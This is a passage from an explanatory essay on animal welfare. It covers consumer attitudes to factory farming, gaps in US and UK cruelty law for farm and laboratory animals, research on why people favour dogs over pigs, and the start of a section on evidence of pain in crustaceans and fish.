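Farms changed much more slowly. A 1968 law made it an offence to cause farm animals unnecessary pain or distress, but ministers left most of the detail to voluntary codes. Standard battery cages, in which a hen couldn't stretch her wings, remained legal in Britain until 2012. The Five Freedoms also put no limit on how many animals a company could keep.

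Farmers had been building the factory farming system for forty years before Harrison's book appeared, and much of the later concern for animals was a reaction to that system. This makes it less surprising that both grew over the same decades.

### Would people buy less if they knew more?

Ignorance must partly explain why concerned people kept buying factory-farmed products. In the Sentience Institute's 2017 survey, 75 per cent of American adults said they usually bought animal products from humanely treated animals, which can't be true if 99 per cent of the animals live on factory farms. Labels add to the confusion. A study of British pig farms, reported by Our World in Data, found better average welfare on free-range farms than on unlabelled ones, but the researchers still scored the lives of pigs on some free-range farms as bad overall.

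If ignorance were the main cause, telling people the facts should change what they buy. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) by assigning 1,332 students at a Californian university to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. The researchers also had 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the first group's purchases and stayed at 52 per cent of the second group's. The class on meat had an effect, but most of the students who had been buying meat evidently kept buying it.

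Other attempts have done worse on average. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur (2025) pooled randomised trials involving about 87,000 people and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, which is very small.

One reason may be that people adjust their beliefs about animals to fit what they eat. Psychologists call caring about animals while eating them the meat paradox. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave 108 students either dried beef or nuts, supposedly for a different study. The students who ate beef then said they owed moral concern to fewer kinds of animal, and gave a cow lower moral status, than those who ate nuts. In a later experiment, Bastian and colleagues (2012) told 66 meat-eaters that one animal would graze in a field and another would go to slaughter.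 The participants rated the animal bound for slaughter as having lower mental capacities.

These were small experiments that recorded what people said minutes after eating a snack or reading a sentence about slaughter. They suggest that weak concern for animals is partly a result of eating meat, not just a reason people do it. They don't show that the effect lasts or is large enough to explain the growth of a global industry.

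### Price, habit and the single shopper

Habit and convenience seem to matter at least as much as argument. Emma Garnett and colleagues (2019) experimented with cafeteria menus at the University of Cambridge. Doubling the share of vegetarian options from a quarter to a half raised vegetarian sales by 7.8 percentage points, about the same as the shift in the ethics-class study, without any need to persuade diners.

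Shoppers will also pay something for better treatment. Beth Clark and colleagues (2017) combined 54 studies of willingness to pay for farm animal welfare and found a small premium. Many such studies ask about hypothetical purchases, and people tend to overstate what they would pay. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), who compared hypothetical and real payments across many kinds of goods, found that the hypothetical payments were higher by a median of 35 per cent. A small premium can support a niche market, but the farmer who loses 30 cents a kilogram can't recover that loss unless enough of his customers pay the premium.

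One shopper can't change how the industry works, but their purchases do affect production on average, even though some people may think their own make no difference. *Compassion by the Pound* (2011), by F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, estimates that when a person gives up a pound of chicken, production falls by only about 0.76 pounds, because the price drops slightly and other people eat some of what that person gave up. For eggs the figure is 0.91. These figures are averages, and most single purchases change nothing, but occasionally one leads a shop to order a whole extra case.

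The belief could still influence behaviour. In *Morals and Markets*, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) let students in Germany choose between taking money and saving a surplus laboratory mouse from being gassed. When students decided alone, 46 per cent let the mouse die for 10 euros. When sellers bargained with buyers over the mouse, 72 per cent of sellers accepted 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech thought that markets let people share the guilt. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) later found that repeating the choice, rather than trading, explained the decline in moral behaviour. If repetition is the cause, the result may apply even better to groceries, which people buy every week.

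A law binds everyone, so a vote should help show whether people who buy factory-farmed food feel powerless to change farming or don't care about the animals. In 2008 nearly 64 per cent of California's voters backed a ban on small cages for hens, when most of the eggs Californians bought came from caged birds. This suggests that many people wanted a change they wouldn't pay for alone. But one vote rarely decides a referendum, so people could also vote for the ban to feel kind, with little effect on what they would pay for eggs.

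### What the industry's influence explains

Producers have worked to keep the public from seeing inside farms. Since 2012, legislators in several American states have proposed laws against undercover filming on farms. Faunalytics reports that most of these failed or were struck down, but some took effect. Animal-cruelty laws also typically exempt farm animals, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes.

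Lobbying helps explain why governments did so little once people objected. It explains much less about how factory farming began, since Steele and her neighbours had little or no lobby and shoppers welcomed cheap chicken. It also doesn't easily explain the small effects in the experiments, where researchers gave people the information directly.

The remaining possibility is that most people's concern is sincere but weak. In one of Ladak's American surveys, 70 per cent reported some discomfort with how the food industry uses animals, and 54 per cent said they were trying to eat fewer animal products. Someone can feel that discomfort and still care more about price, taste and convenience. Weak concern fits people's purchases better than no concern, which wouldn't explain the small premiums or the students' receipts. It also strengthens the other explanations, because a little ignorance or inconvenience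 is enough to outweigh it.

### Growth in Asia and Latin America

Much of the recent growth has come from countries where people used to eat very little meat. The average person in China had less than 5 kg of meat a year in 1961 and now has more than 60 kg. Faunalytics finds that China kills the most land animals, nearly twice as many as the second-place United States, but that Belarus and Guyana kill the most per person.

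The OECD's *Meat*, which covers 2026 to 2035, projects that world meat consumption will rise by 12 per cent to about 412 million tonnes, with roughly three-quarters of the increase in middle-income countries. Outside China and India, the largest increases are in Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Vietnam. In parts of Asia, commercial farms are replacing backyard pig-keeping. Annual pork consumption per person should rise most in Latin America, by about 1.2 kg. Africa's meat consumption is set to grow by about 32 per cent, mostly because of population growth.

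Poultry accounts for 29 million of the extra tonnes and beef for 6 million. At the yields used earlier, that means about 17 billion more chickens a year but only about 17 million more cattle.

In rich countries, meat consumption per person is levelling off. The OECD attributes this to ageing populations, the price of red meat, and concerns about health, the environment and animal welfare, so sympathy for animals is only part of the explanation. The number of animals killed can also rise while the weight of meat eaten stays level. Faunalytics finds that the number of pigs killed per person is falling in Europe and Oceania, while the number of chickens is rising slightly on every continent except Africa.

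Comparing American opinion polls with worldwide slaughter therefore exaggerates the gap between attitudes and behaviour, because many of the new meat-eaters were never in those polls. But they too appear to think that animals can feel. In a 2018 survey that Open Philanthropy cites, between 62 and 79 per cent of people in each of four countries (the United States, Brazil, India and Russia) agreed that animals used for food feel pain about as much as humans do. Indians eat far less meat than Brazilians, so belief in animal pain is evidently a poor guide to how much meat a country eats.

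## Which animals does the law leave unprotected?

Most anti-cruelty laws forbid "unnecessary" suffering, and courts generally judge what is necessary by the purpose for which people already keep the animal. As a result, these laws don't require farmers to give up cheap but painful methods.

In a typical cruelty case, the court asks whether the defendant had a legitimate purpose and whether he hurt the animal more than the purpose required. Producing meat counts as legitimate, so the court asks only whether the farmer could reasonably have produced the pork with less pain, not whether anyone needs to eat it. A pig farmer can say that a crate too narrow for the animal to turn round in saves space and labour, but a man who keeps his dog in one will struggle to name a purpose for it.

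Farmers can still lose such cases. The English case *Ford v Wiley* (1889) concerned a farmer who had sawn off the horns of his grown cattle, as some of his neighbours did, because hornless cattle sold for more and were easier to keep together. The judges held that these advantages didn't justify so much pain, and that his sincere belief in the practice didn't excuse him.

### Exemptions for whatever is normal

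Many American legislatures have stopped courts from judging whether common farming practices are cruel. *Beyond the Law* (Wolfson, 1996) counted 28 states whose cruelty laws exempted farming practices that were "accepted", "common", "customary" or "normal". Some states also left poultry out of their cruelty laws. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Customary Cruelty in the Farm Industry* points out that legislatures don't define the customary practices, so a practice becomes legal when enough companies use it. *Foxes in the Hen House* (Wolfson and Sullivan, 2004) argues that the industry has in effect gained the power to decide what counts as criminal cruelty to its own animals.

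If a company invents a tighter cage, the first farm to install it isn't following any custom, so a prosecutor could in principle bring a case. If nobody does, and most of the industry adopts the cage, every farm that uses it is then safe from prosecution, although the cage hasn't changed. Wolfson warned that exemptions let the industry develop new cruel practices in this way without fear of punishment. The exemptions don't protect a worker who beats a pig in anger, and they usually don't protect an owner who lets his herd starve, so prosecutors can still pursue individual sadism and neglect.

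Exemptions have a serious defence. Farmers need to know in advance what is legal, and "unnecessary" is a vague standard for sending someone to prison. Farmers and vets also know things that jurors may not. For example, cutting off a lamb's tail looks cruel, but it can prevent flies from laying eggs in soiled wool and the maggots from eating into the lamb. Stricter rules can also raise food prices, which matters most to poor households.

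However, detailed written rules would give farmers at least as much certainty as custom does, and the European Union has written such rules for several kinds of farm animal. The argument from expertise was stronger when a farmer who neglected his animals usually lost money. According to *Farm-Animal Welfare, Legislation, and Trade*, factory farming broke this link between good care and profit. Customary methods are now mostly those that survived competition on cost. In 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected a state agriculture department rule that classed practices as humane if veterinary schools and agricultural colleges commonly taught them, because teaching a practice widely doesn't make it humane.

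The argument about prices is harder to dismiss, since some reforms would make food more expensive, and a state with strict rules may end up importing eggs from one with lax rules. But this is a reason to weigh the money each practice saves against the suffering it causes. A customary-practice exemption doesn't do that, because it protects a practice whether it saves a dollar a bird or a tenth of a cent.

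Broad exemptions in cruelty laws also raise a question of fairness between defendants, because a pet owner may go to prison for something a farmer can do every day. North Carolina's cruelty statute has exemptions covering nine situations. Reppy (2007) argues in *Broad Exemptions in Animal-Cruelty Statutes Unconstitutionally Deny Equal Protection of the Law* that such exemptions are unconstitutional.

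### Three federal laws and the animals they miss

No federal statute governs how American farmers treat animals on the farm. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, lists several failed attempts to pass one. A 1989 bill to limit the use of crates too small for veal calves to turn around in never reached a vote of the full House, and a 2008 bill against cruelty to farm animals had six cosponsors but never received a hearing.

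The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 regulates laboratories, animal dealers and exhibitors such as zoos. Its definition of "animal", in *Title 7* of the U.S. Code, excludes livestock and poultry used for food or fibre, so the Act covers a pig used in a heart-surgery experiment but not one raised for meat. Laboratories reported about 82,000 sheep, pigs and other farm animals in fiscal 2025, according to the *Annual Report Summary* (2026) from APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's inspection service. The United States raises about 10 billion land animals for food each year, so the Act covers roughly eight farm animals for every million it excludes.

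The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs, sheep and "other livestock" insensible to pain before killing them, with an exception for religious slaughter. The Department of Agriculture reads "other livestock" as excluding poultry. Its separate poultry rules mainly address the quality of the meat, and they require "good commercial practices", a standard based on what the industry does.

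The Twenty-Eight Hour Law, which dates from 1873, requires carriers transporting animals across state lines to unload them for food, water and at least five hours' rest after 28 hours, or 36 if the owner asks. Until 2006 the Department of Agriculture maintained that the law didn't apply to trucks, although they had replaced trains for most livestock decades earlier. The department still doesn't apply the law to poultry. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.

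The slaughter and transport laws each leave out about 98 per cent of farmed land animals. Americans slaughter roughly 130 million pigs, 32 million cattle and 2 million sheep a year. These 164 million animals are 1.6 per cent of the 10 billion farmed land animals slaughtered annually. The share left out would be higher if fish were included.

### How many mice?

The Animal Welfare Act originally listed a few animals it covered and let the Secretary of Agriculture decide which other warm-blooded animals to add. The Department of Agriculture used this discretion to exclude birds and the usual laboratory rats and mice (Federal Register, 1999). Campaigners sued, and the department agreed to start writing rules that would cover these animals. The research industry's association tried and failed to have the agreement thrown out, but in May 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act itself (Leary,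 2017).

The exclusion applies only to animals bred for research, so the official statistics still include rats and birds that were not. APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2025) lists 971 chinstrap penguins and four Norway rats for fiscal 2024, although laboratories breed Norway rats in huge numbers.

Carbone (2021), in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, obtained figures from 16 large institutions and found that rats and mice made up about 99.3 per cent of their mammals. The Act therefore covered the other 0.7 per cent. Laboratories across the country had reported 780,070 covered mammals for 2017–18, which gives:

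780,070 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 111 million mammals in all

Carbone's own estimate is 111.5 million rats and mice a year. Researchers objected strongly. Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021), in *#FactCheckNeeded*, pointed out that the 16 institutions were less than 2 per cent of the country's facilities, and EARA's *US rodent numbers row* reports that the industry's association called the figure a huge overestimate. The criticism has some merit, because large institutions may keep unusually many mice for every dog or rabbit, and Carbone's method applies their ratio to all other facilities. *Fracture Healing Research*, a review of bone studies, cites a much lower estimate of 11 to 23 million research animals of all kinds. But even if the total were 11 million, the Act would leave out about 93 per cent of them, so the dispute affects the number of unprotected animals far more than their share of the total.

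| Law | Main animals left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare Act, farms | All animals raised for food | Nearly 100% of farmed animals |
| Animal Welfare Act, laboratories | Rats, mice and birds bred for research; fish | About 93 to 99% of laboratory animals |
| Humane Methods of Slaughter Act | Poultry and fish | About 98% of farmed land animals |
| Twenty-Eight Hour Law | Poultry and fish | About 98% of farmed land animals |

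Many mice excluded from the Animal Welfare Act still have some protection, because institutions that receive federal health research money must follow a policy covering all vertebrates. A private company that uses only mice and takes no such money may face no federal welfare rules. The Act doesn't guarantee that the animals it covers will be free from pain. In 2025 laboratories reported 48,436 covered animals whose pain they had not relieved, and three-quarters of them were guinea pigs and hamsters.

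Governments can count the smaller animals used in research, as Britain does. Mice, fish, rats and birds accounted for 95 per cent of the country's 2.54 million procedures on animals in 2025, while cats, dogs and monkeys accounted for 0.2 per cent (Hobson, 2026, *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025*).

### Europe's rules and the fast-growing chicken

The European Union regulates farms directly. It sets minimum standards for calves, meat chickens and laying hens, and its rules on transport and slaughter cover poultry (Gilgen, 2020). Britain kept most of these rules when it left the EU. By contrast, China, which kills more land animals than any other country, still had no general anti-cruelty law in 2025, although it had rules on wildlife and laboratory animals. American statutes give farm animals more protection than that, but an exemption for customary practices removes much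 of it where farming is most intensive.

England also has a general rule that looks strict. Paragraph 29 of a schedule to its 2007 farm regulations forbids keeping a farm animal unless, given its breeding, it can reasonably be expected to live without harm to its health or welfare. The Humane League UK, a charity, argued that the government had misread this rule by permitting chickens that grow to more than 2 kg in five or six weeks. Its evidence linked such breeds to leg deformities, organ failure and chronic pain. These breeds make up about 98 per cent of the British meat chicken market, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment in controversial chicken farming case* (2023).

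The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023. The Court of Appeal's *Humane League UK v Secretary of State for Environment* (2024) explains why the charity lost again, even though the judges agreed with much of its reading of the rule. They held that:

- The rule concerns harm that comes from the breed itself and that better housing couldn't prevent.
- Harm counts even if it isn't obvious, but not if it is minor or brief.
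- A farmer can't set higher productivity against the harm.
- Anyone keeping these chickens should know about the controversy and take some steps to look into it.

The test doesn't depend on custom, so a breed can fail it even if nearly every farmer keeps that breed. But the judges couldn't decide whether these chickens fail it. The government disputed the scientific trials, and the charity had brought a judicial review, which isn't designed to settle scientific disagreements. By the end of the hearing, the charity was asking only for a ruling on what paragraph 29 meant.

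The charity called the judgment a victory and said it could now bring private prosecutions, according to Farmers Weekly's *Appeals judge throws out case against modern broiler rearing*. The government saw no need to change its policy, and stressed in a written answer to Parliament in July 2026 that the court had not declared the breeds unlawful or found fault with that policy. So although the rule has no exemption for customary practice, it has not yet stopped farmers from raising the usual breeds. To change that, someone would have to prove the harm in a criminal court, or the government would have to act on its own.

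### Inspectors, lawsuits and cameras

British farmers who break animal welfare law have little reason to expect prosecution. Officials inspected 2.2 per cent of farms in 2024, according to figures from the Animal Law Foundation, a campaign group, cited in *Report demands animal law enforcement reform* (Webb, 2025). Edie Bowles writes in the Law Gazette that more than a quarter of the inspections found breaches, and that 2.2 per cent of confirmed breaches led to prosecution. For every 10,000 farms, that is 220 inspections, at least 55 farms with a breach and about one prosecution. Some breaches may be trivial, and the breach rate across all farms is probably lower, because inspectors often visit in response to a complaint.

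Officials watch slaughterhouses much more closely. The FSA's *Annual Animal Welfare Report 2025/26* (2026), from Britain's food safety regulator, records 6 per cent more breaches in England and Wales than the year before, but slightly fewer affected animals. The rise in breaches could mean worse treatment or better detection.

If officials do nothing, a private person in England can usually start a prosecution, as was possible under Martin's Act. Americans mostly have to persuade a public prosecutor to act. To sue the federal government, they need standing, which requires showing that they themselves have suffered an injury that a court could remedy. In 1998 an appeals court granted standing to Marc Jurnove, who had repeatedly visited a game farm on Long Island and was distressed by how its primates lived. Few people could show a similar injury over chickens, because hardly anyone visits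 a chicken shed. When consumers and slaughterhouse workers challenged the exclusion of poultry from the slaughter law, another appeals court ruled in 2009 that they lacked standing, so it never decided whether the exclusion was legal.

Without welfare inspectors on farms, the public learns about conditions in American sheds largely from activists who take jobs there and film in secret. Several states responded with what critics call "ag-gag" laws. Some ban unauthorised recording, some make it a crime to lie on a job application, and some require anyone who films cruelty to hand over the footage quickly, which stops an investigator from documenting a pattern. Idaho passed its law in 2014, after activists released a video of workers beating dairy cows. In 2018 an appeals court struck down the ban on recording for violating free speech. It upheld a ban on getting a job by deception with intent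 to harm the employer, which can be enough to deter an undercover investigator.

### The American agenda of 2026

The Trump administration has made animal welfare a visible priority, mostly for dogs. In February 2026, the US Department of Agriculture announced a joint campaign with three other departments against negligent dog breeders, dog fighting and illegal dog imports (USDA, 2026). The department also asked the public how to update its standards for dog care, which had not had a major revision in more than three decades (APHIS, *USDA Seeks Public Input on Updating Dog Welfare Regulations*, 2026).

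WTAQ's *USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare* (2026) reprints the US Department of Agriculture's September progress report. The department had inspected dog breeders and brokers more than 2,000 times that year, denied or terminated eight licences, suspended six and revoked five. It had also set up a new enforcement unit and planned to propose stronger dog standards in 2027. It was sending reminders of the rules to just over 2,000 breeding facilities, so inspectors may be visiting each facility about once a year on average, compared with once every 45 years for a farm at the British rate.

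The agenda extends beyond dogs. The health department reported more than 20 actions to advance research methods based on human biology and reduce unnecessary animal testing, which could spare mice that the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover. Horses have done less well. According to Mike-DefendAnimals (2026), in *USDA Delays Remaining Horse-Protection Reforms Until December 2027*, the agriculture department postponed the remaining 2024 amendments to its horse-protection rules until the end of 2027 and separately proposed replacing them. Those rules target "soring", in which trainers deliberately hurt a show horse's legs to make it step higher.

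Scott-Reid (2026) points out in *Trump’s ‘New Era of Animal Welfare’ Excludes Almost All Farm Animals* that the programme leaves out almost all of the 10 billion land animals Americans farm for food each year. Officials can't use the Animal Welfare Act to help these animals unless Congress changes the Act's definition of an animal. But the department excludes poultry from the slaughter law based on its own reading of "other livestock", which it could at least try to revise without Congress.

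## Why are dogs protected and pigs not?

People in Western countries tend to care most about pets and a good deal about attractive wild animals such as dolphins. They care less about farm animals, and least about pests. Differences between the animals' minds don't explain this order. According to research that Caviola and colleagues cite, pigs and dogs have similar mental and emotional abilities, and pigs pass a weak version of the mirror test, which checks for self-awareness.

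### How strong the preference is

Caviola and colleagues asked 140 Americans to split 100 points between a charity for dogs and one for pigs, and promised to donate real money in the same proportions. Either charity could spare one animal one day of suffering for $10, so nobody had reason to think money would do more for dogs. On average, the dogs got 69 points and the pigs 31.

The participants also thought that dogs were slightly more intelligent than pigs and better able to suffer, which may explain part of the gap. But such beliefs don't explain every choice, since the same people gave 72 points to severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to chimpanzees, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent.

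People with higher scores on the researchers' six-item Speciesism Scale favoured dogs more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for beliefs about intelligence and suffering. But it isn't clear what the scale measures. Piazza (2026), in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, points out that five of the six items are about approval of using animals, for example in circuses. Only one, "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", comes close to testing whether people give animals' interests less weight than equal human interests. None compares one kind of animal with another, because the researchers dropped an item about caring for pigs as people care for dogs. High scorers may simply be comfortable with using animals, and such people could be expected to give less to pigs.

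The preference for pets also shows up in ordinary language. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin et al., 2022) used software that represents words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts placed close together. The study covered news, tweets, phone conversations, film scripts and old books, in collections of up to about 100 billion words. It measured whether words for each group of animals lay closer to words such as "care" and "sympathy" than to words such as "neglect" and "apathy", and did the same for words about value and worthlessness. The table gives the differences from pets in standard deviations.

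| Group compared with pets | Concern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.26 higher (could be chance) | 0.42 higher |
| Appealing wild animals | 0.79 lower | 0.19 lower (could be chance) |
| Farm animals | 0.42 lower | 0.75 lower |
| Unappealing wild animals | 0.70 lower | 0.79 lower |

The researchers found no reliable difference between pets and people in how closely they were associated with words of concern. Other animals didn't rank as expected, and farm animals came out closer to those words than dolphins, chimps, bears and kangaroos did. Perhaps this is because farmers talk about caring for sheep and helping cows, whatever their reasons. Some of the animal names, including "bear", "bat", "duck" and "turkey", have other meanings, which may also have affected the results. The study is good evidence that English speakers set pets apart from other animals, but its ranking of those other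 animals is unreliable.

Individuals also disagree about the ranking. Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, analysed judgements of moral concern by 836 people in four countries. Some of the variation came from the being judged, since most people care more about certain beings than others. Some came from the person judging, since some people care more about all beings. An equally large part came from specific combinations of person and being. For example, one person may be unusually fond of snakes and another of cows. A ranking of species is therefore an average that may fit few people exactly.

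### Children and the sinking boats

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% human, 28% dog | 85% human, 8% dog |
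| One human or one pig | 57% human, 18% pig | 93% human, 3% pig |

The rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs and 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. The adult figure in the paper's abstract, "almost all", is an overstatement for dogs.

The researchers combined each person's answers into a score from about −15 (always save the animals) to 15 (always save the humans). Children averaged 0.2 when the animals were dogs and 4.6 when they were pigs. Adults averaged 9.9 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. The children were far less inclined than adults to put humans first, but they already preferred dogs to pigs. The gap between dogs and pigs was larger among children, perhaps because the adults scored so near the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference.

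Adults put humans first more often than children do, and this seems to be at least partly because they have a stronger preference for their own species, not just because they care more about intelligence. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less clever, though all of them could feel pain equally. Children in the United States were less likely than adults to save a clever person over an equally clever monkey, and the general pattern was the same in Spain.

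Where adults get this preference is less certain. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When development constricts our moral circle* that children may pick it up from the people around them, or may come to realise that helping one individual can leave less for another. Learning about trade-offs would explain why people become choosier as they get older, but not why they choose humans. According to TABLE, a platform for debate about food, McGuire, Palmer and Faber found in 2022 that children are also less likely than adults to classify farm animals as food. That fits social learning, since many city children see pigs in picture books well before they learn that people eat them.

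### Looks, bonds, minds and labels

Wilks and Caviola cite research showing that people feel less empathy for species more distant from us in evolution, which helps explain why chimpanzees get more sympathy than snails. But this doesn't explain why dogs are protected and pigs aren't, since both are equally distant from us and rats are closer than either.

Appearance probably matters more for wild animals than for pets. In the language study, appealing wild animals were valued almost as much as pets but did not attract similar concern. Leach and colleagues suggest that people think a dolphin is worth preserving because it is beautiful or intelligent, but are concerned about a dog because they live with it and look after it.

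These social bonds better explain the gap between dogs and pigs. In the first boat study, children who regularly spent time with dogs scored −2.3 when the animals were dogs and 3.0 when they were pigs, a gap of 5.3 points. The other children scored 2.4 and 6.0, a gap of about 3.6. Spending time with dogs may therefore widen the gap, but it was still about two-thirds as large among children who didn't do so regularly. Children can also learn from other people or from stories that dogs are friends.

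People also favour animals they think are intelligent. Yet in the boat study, children made very different choices from adults, even though both groups gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel. Beliefs about animals' minds are also a doubtful explanation because people may adjust them to fit what they eat, as the meat paradox experiments suggested.

Thinking of an animal as food can be enough to reduce people's moral concern for it. In a 2011 experiment, the psychologists Boyka Bratanova, Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian described a tree kangaroo, an animal few participants could have had opinions about. Participants who were told that local people ate it rated it as less able to suffer than other participants did, and this in turn lowered their moral concern for it. Mentioning that people killed the animal made no significant difference.

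Classing an animal as food can also stop people from using what they know about its mind. Marshall and colleagues describe a study in which Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza presented animals to children and adults as either intelligent or unintelligent. The study included animals that are familiar foods, such as chickens, and animals that are not, such as the kakapo, a flightless parrot. Adults were more likely than children to ignore the information about intelligence when the animal was a familiar food. If this is typical, evidence that pigs are intelligent will help pigs less than similar evidence would help parrots.

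The label "pest" seems to work in a similar way. In *The Moral Status of Mice* (1988), the psychologist Harold Herzog described an American university building where researchers needed a committee's approval for experiments on mice. Other mice ran loose in the corridors, and staff caught them on sticky boards that could hold them all night. Herzog doubted that the committee would have approved an experiment that glued mice to cardboard. Most of the loose mice had escaped from the laboratory, so they had lost their protection by leaving their cages, although their looks, minds and kinship with humans had not changed.

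Rats spoil food and spread disease, which gives people reasons to kill them that don't apply to pets. Those reasons could justify killing a rat, but they don't explain indifference to how it dies. Common rat poisons, for example, cause internal bleeding over several days.

### Dogs, horses and whales

In January 2024 South Korea's National Assembly voted 208 to 0 to end the dog meat trade. From February 2027, killing a dog for food will carry up to three years in prison, and breeding or selling dogs for meat up to two. Eating dog will still be legal. When the law passed, about 1,500 farms held nearly half a million dogs.

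In the years before the vote, more South Koreans kept dogs as pets and fewer ate them, though dogs can't have become more sentient. In Gallup Korea polls, the share of people who had eaten dog in the past year fell from 27 per cent in 2015 to 8 per cent in 2022. Farmers argued that meat dogs were a different kind of animal from pets, but evidently persuaded few legislators. The law required major changes from the farmers but few from most voters, who had already stopped eating dog.

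Horses moved more slowly from food to pet. Caviola and colleagues note that people in Western countries ate horses for centuries, and that horses' moral status seems to have risen as the practice declined. Leach and colleagues put "horse" with the pets in their word lists. But being seen as a pet doesn't always save an animal from slaughter. The last horse slaughterhouses in the United States closed in 2007. Congress's audit office later found that dealers sent nearly 138,000 American horses to Canada and Mexico for slaughter in 2010, about as many as had been slaughtered before the closures, and that these horses traveled farther.

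Whales went from an industrial raw material to a symbol of nature. Countries signed a whaling convention in 1946 partly so that the industry could continue in an orderly way, and in 1982 its members voted to halt commercial whaling. The cause is harder to isolate than in South Korea. By 1982, whalers had killed almost three million whales in the twentieth century and nearly wiped out several species, so there was less industry left to defend. Recordings of humpback song, popular in the 1970s, also gave people a new reason to think that whales had interesting minds. Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted whales commercially since the halt.

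### Where conservation money goes

A species' charisma, the popular appeal that makes it easy to raise money for, has a large effect on conservation budgets. In 1996 the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman found that an animal's size and type explained American spending on endangered species better than scientific measures such as how endangered it was. About half the money they traced went to ten species, including the bald eagle and the grizzly bear. In a study of more than 14,000 conservation projects around the world, Benoit Guénard and colleagues (2025) found that about 83 per cent of the funding went to vertebrates. Invertebrates, which make up the great majority of animal species, got less than 7 per cent.

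Some of this imbalance is defensible. Large animals need a lot of land, and a forest reserved for tigers also shelters beetles. Conservationists also mostly aim to save species rather than to spare individuals pain, so their budgets measure moral concern only indirectly. But Guénard and colleagues also found that 29 per cent of the money went to species that weren't threatened, which is hard to explain by need.

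### Does affection for dogs spread?

Love of dogs could be a first step towards caring about pigs, or it could make people less likely to help pigs by letting them feel that they are already good to animals.

The boat study offers some support for the idea that concern for dogs spreads to other animals. Children who regularly spent time with dogs were also less inclined to put humans before pigs. But the children were not assigned dogs at random, and parents who keep a dog may teach kindness to animals in general. In a smaller study, Wilks and Caviola asked 61 children what a person who always does the right thing would do, and found no such effect. Among the adults in the first study, the difference for pigs was small enough to be due to chance.

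*Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* (2024) reports that vegetarians and vegans attribute more mind and moral standing to animals than meat-eaters do, including to animals that many people loathe. People who come to care about farm animals may then come to care about other animals too, or people who already care about all animals may be more likely to give up meat.

Historically, concern for pets was not much of a first step towards concern for other animals, since Britain's early cruelty laws covered cattle before dogs. More recently, Americans have given dogs steadily better lives while eating far more chickens. In South Korea, some restaurants that used to serve dog stew now serve goat, and imports of goat meat have risen sharply. On present evidence, affection for a favoured species mostly seems not to extend to others, at least in adults. But this doesn't show that it reduces concern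 for other animals, since a dog owner who ignores pigs might have ignored them without the dog.

Researchers could test this by following people who apply to adopt a dog. If some get one at once and others have to wait, for reasons unrelated to their attitudes, the two groups should start out alike. If the new owners cared more about pigs or bought less pork a year later than the people still waiting, that would suggest that affection for a dog extends to other animals. No difference between the groups would suggest that it doesn't. There would be good evidence that loving a dog satisfies the wish to be kind to animals only if the owners did less for pigs than the people still waiting.

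South Korea's ban on the dog meat trade, which takes effect in 2027, offers a rougher test. If affection for dogs spreads to other animals, South Korea is likely to tighten its rules for pigs and chickens sooner than similar countries that never had a dog meat trade.

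## Does evidence that an animal can feel change the law?

In 2021 the British government agreed to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in law because of a scientific review. This is probably the clearest case of evidence about animals' feelings changing a statute, but British restaurants were still boiling lobsters alive in 2026.

### Telling pain from a reflex

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of something harmful, and it usually triggers a reflex, as when someone touches a hot pan and pulls away before it hurts. Pain is the unpleasant experience that may follow. According to *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, scientists consider all animals capable of nociception, so flinching is poor evidence of pain. Researchers look instead for behaviour that a simple reflex wouldn't produce.

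One such behaviour is tending a wound. *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* describes an experiment in which trout injected in the lips with acid rubbed their lips on the bottom of the tank and rocked abnormally. Trout injected with saline did neither, and morphine reduced both behaviours. Prawns groomed an antenna that researchers had brushed with acid or caustic soda, but groomed it less if it had been numbed first.

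Painkillers are an ambiguous test, though, because a local anaesthetic blocks signals from the wound and so would weaken a reflex as well as pain. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, numbed prawns' eyestalks before applying caustic soda. The prawns groomed the eyestalk less, but the anaesthetic itself also seemed to irritate it.

Trade-offs between pain and reward are harder to dismiss as reflexes. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported in 2009 that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave if the shell was a kind they liked less. The crabs were at least combining information about the shock and the shell before acting, although a simple machine could do that too.

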